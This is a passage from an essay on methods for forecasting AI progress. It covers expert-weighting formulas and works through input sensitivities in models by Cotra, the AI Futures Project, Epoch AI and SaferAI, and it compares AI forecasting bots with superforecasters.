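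Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities, so they avoided the most basic error. Their target was also very demanding, and a low answer isn't wrong just because the chain of steps is long. People can make the opposite mistake, overestimating a probability, by listing many separate ways for something to happen. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 18%, but someone who gives each route 5% will get about 40%. With either kind of list, it is safer to merge items that nobody has separate evidence about, and to ask a few people for the overall probability before they see the individual items.

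### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The forecaster also has to decide how to combine the answers when five economists disagree about the same part of the forecast. The usual choice is a simple average. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. His method is now common in studies of volcanoes, nuclear safety and disease.

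Each expert answers perhaps ten questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each one, they give a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value that has a 5% chance of being too low. If they are well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. Cooke measures how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

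D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in the i-th of the four ranges, and pᵢ is the share expected there. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least that large by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

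Suppose the correct answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one economist's four ranges. D is about 0.9 and the calibration score is 0.83. A more confident economist gives narrower ranges, and the same answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so D is about 15 and the score is 0.002. Even if the second economist's information score were twice as high, the first would get more than 200 times the second's weight.

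Weights that fit one set of questions may not work on others, so the fair test is to set the weights on some questions and score them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies in 2017, and the weighted combination beat the simple average in 26. It scored better because its ranges were narrower, although its calibration was somewhat worse than the simple average's.

For AI, the method should work best on parts of the forecast with frequent, measurable results. Chip analysts could estimate shipments for a quarter whose figures aren't out yet, and economists could estimate the results of the next survey of AI use at work. It is much less certain that the experts who did best on these questions would also be best at forecasting 2040. Cooke's weights should also be used only to combine answers about the same part, because they don't show whether to believe an economist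 or an AI researcher when the two have answered different questions.

### Cotra's model

Several groups have built models that combine the parts of an AI forecast, but the inputs often come from fewer kinds of specialist than the parts would suggest. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a model to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, software that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She chose a range for how much computing the training would take, relying partly on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain. She then made her own forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending.

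After the 2022 XPT tournament, the organisers replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' answers, but kept her estimate of the training compute required. Hadshar reports the results.

| Chance that the computing is affordable by | Cotra's inputs | With superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The training requirement was the same in both columns, so it can't explain the difference. Much of the difference probably comes from the superforecasters' forecasts of spending on training runs, which soon proved far too low. Replacing one generalist's spending forecast with those of several dozen other generalists made this input less accurate, whereas a supply analyst could have improved it.

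XPT participants also forecast the date of "advanced AI" directly, with medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. These dates are for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. That is a different question from the one Cotra's model addresses, though people sometimes read the dates as results of her model.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI that could fully replace human labour by 2070 at 13%. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the computing needed for such AI will be affordable by then. The comparison is rough because the respondents and definitions differ, but many superforecasters apparently doubted that enough computing would produce such AI. That doubt concerns the training requirement, which may matter more than all the other inputs and is the only one they weren't asked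 to replace.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model first relied on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028. New METR data led him to shorten his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

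METR supplied the measurements, but Kokotajlo used his own judgement to set the required horizon. At four months per doubling, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the date forward by about six months. The date also depends on whether the doublings keep getting faster. The best 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about three and a half years, in autumn 2029, which is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median.

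Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August, one using company revenue and one using how much AI speeds up coding. The speedup method, which they prefer, has a simple version:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1)/(present speedup − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of 5 months, a needed speedup of 20 and a present speedup of 2. The table changes one of these at a time.

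| Input changed | Source of the new value | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present speedup of 1.2 | top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought too low | 33 |
| Present speedup of 4 | survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 15 |
| Needed speedup of 32 | the full AI Futures Model | 25 |

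The present speedup matters most here, but the evidence for it is poor. Much of that evidence comes from staff at one company, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to Eli Lifland and another researcher in setting his 5-month doubling time, so the three authors' forecasts are less independent than they appear.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. Each author then weighted the methods by judgement, and the resulting medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. (They moved their forecasts earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic.)

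All these dates assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible, so policy specialists can add an estimate of the chance of a slowdown. If the chance of an automated coder by January 2029 is 50% on that assumption, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects computing, automation and economic growth. It draws on more fields than the other models, as its default inputs show.

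| Input | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to train AI that can do every task | 3 × 10³⁶ operations | Cotra's 2020 work |
| Computing to run AI on the hardest tasks | 10²⁴ operations a year | Carlsmith's brain estimate, adjusted upwards |
| Ease of replacing one kind of work with another | −0.65 (negative values mean the kinds of work need each other) | economists' studies of the whole economy |
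| Time to expand the stock of chips | 2 years | construction records for 635 chip factories |
| "FLOP gap" | about 0.55 | the authors' judgement, on weak evidence |

The FLOP gap mainly determines how gradual automation is. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so training compute must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰·⁸ for AI to automate everything. With a FLOP gap of 0.55, AI can do 20% of tasks when 55% of that growth, measured in powers of ten, remains.

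If effective computing (which also counts better algorithms) grew tenfold every year, AI would automate 20% of tasks after about five years and all tasks after about eleven. With a FLOP gap of 0.8, it would automate 20% after two years, but full automation would still take eleven. In the real model, early automation also raises output and pays for more chips. The FLOP gap is therefore the input that most affects the economy in the next few years, and no specialist has measured it.

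The training requirement matters more for the date of full automation. *GATE* allows a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a difference of eight years if compute grows tenfold a year. *GATE* takes its central value from Cotra, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right. A forecaster who averaged them would count her estimate twice.

The model also accounts for little of what diffusion economists know. In it, tasks are automated once enough computing exists, whether or not firms have reorganised, and a single planner decides how much to invest. Someone using the model for the office-work question would need to add a delay for adoption.

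### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models by the nonprofit SaferAI, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The researchers used threat reports and past cases to estimate these values for attacks made without AI, and one security expert reviewed each model.

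Of the 43 security experts asked to estimate how AI would change the numbers in the models, nine took part. They covered only one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, because each expert had to give about 50 estimates with reasons. They answered once, discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, and answered again. For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated answers for five imaginary experts, and one real expert looked for implausible answers.

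The researchers asked experts for each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step had worked. This accounts for the dependence between steps if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. The researchers gave the experts equal weight and took all the numbers in each simulation run from a single expert.

Multiplying each person's answers together before averaging across people can give a very different forecast from averaging each factor first. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged and another thinks it will double each of them. Their totals are 1 and 16 times the present risk, which average 8.5. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 1.5⁴, or about 5. A forecaster who asks a different group about each factor can't see whether people who give high answers on one factor also give high answers on the others, which is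 another reason to ask some people for the whole forecast.

No single factor drove the results across the nine models. In the ransomware model, it mattered more whether the estimates came from human or simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the human experts' estimated increase in risk more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Security specialists could improve the models most by checking the quantities, starting with those in the eight models that no human panel has estimated.

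### AI systems for the remaining parts

Some parts of a forecast have no obvious specialist, or none who can answer in time. For the office-work question, these might include the chance of a recession, or of a war that interrupts chip supplies. AI forecasting systems are now a reasonable choice for these parts, at least when the question is ordinary and the answer will be known soon.

The leading system on the ForecastBench test in July 2026, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear evidence that it was less accurate than superforecasters (p = 0.41). Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were easy to answer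 from records. It also suspects that some systems largely copy prices from prediction markets. Such copying would matter more for forecasts on subjects with no market.

In Metaculus's contests, the ten best bots have almost caught up with the professionals. Wilson reports that they trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistically insignificant gap. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so adding more forecasters to an average doesn't help if most of them are poor. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

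The evidence is much weaker for conditional questions, the kind a combined forecast mostly needs. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. People he spoke to there, who were preparing a better test, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. AI systems also tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before AI solved one.

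An AI system could estimate the chance of a war that interrupts chip supplies, while capability specialists estimate how such a war would affect AI progress. If the system gives the war a 10% chance, and the specialists give rapid progress a 53% chance without the war and 20% with it, the combined figure is about 50%. The specialists have to leave the war out of their 53%, or the forecast will count it twice. The system also shouldn't count as an independent check on the specialists if it has read their published forecasts.
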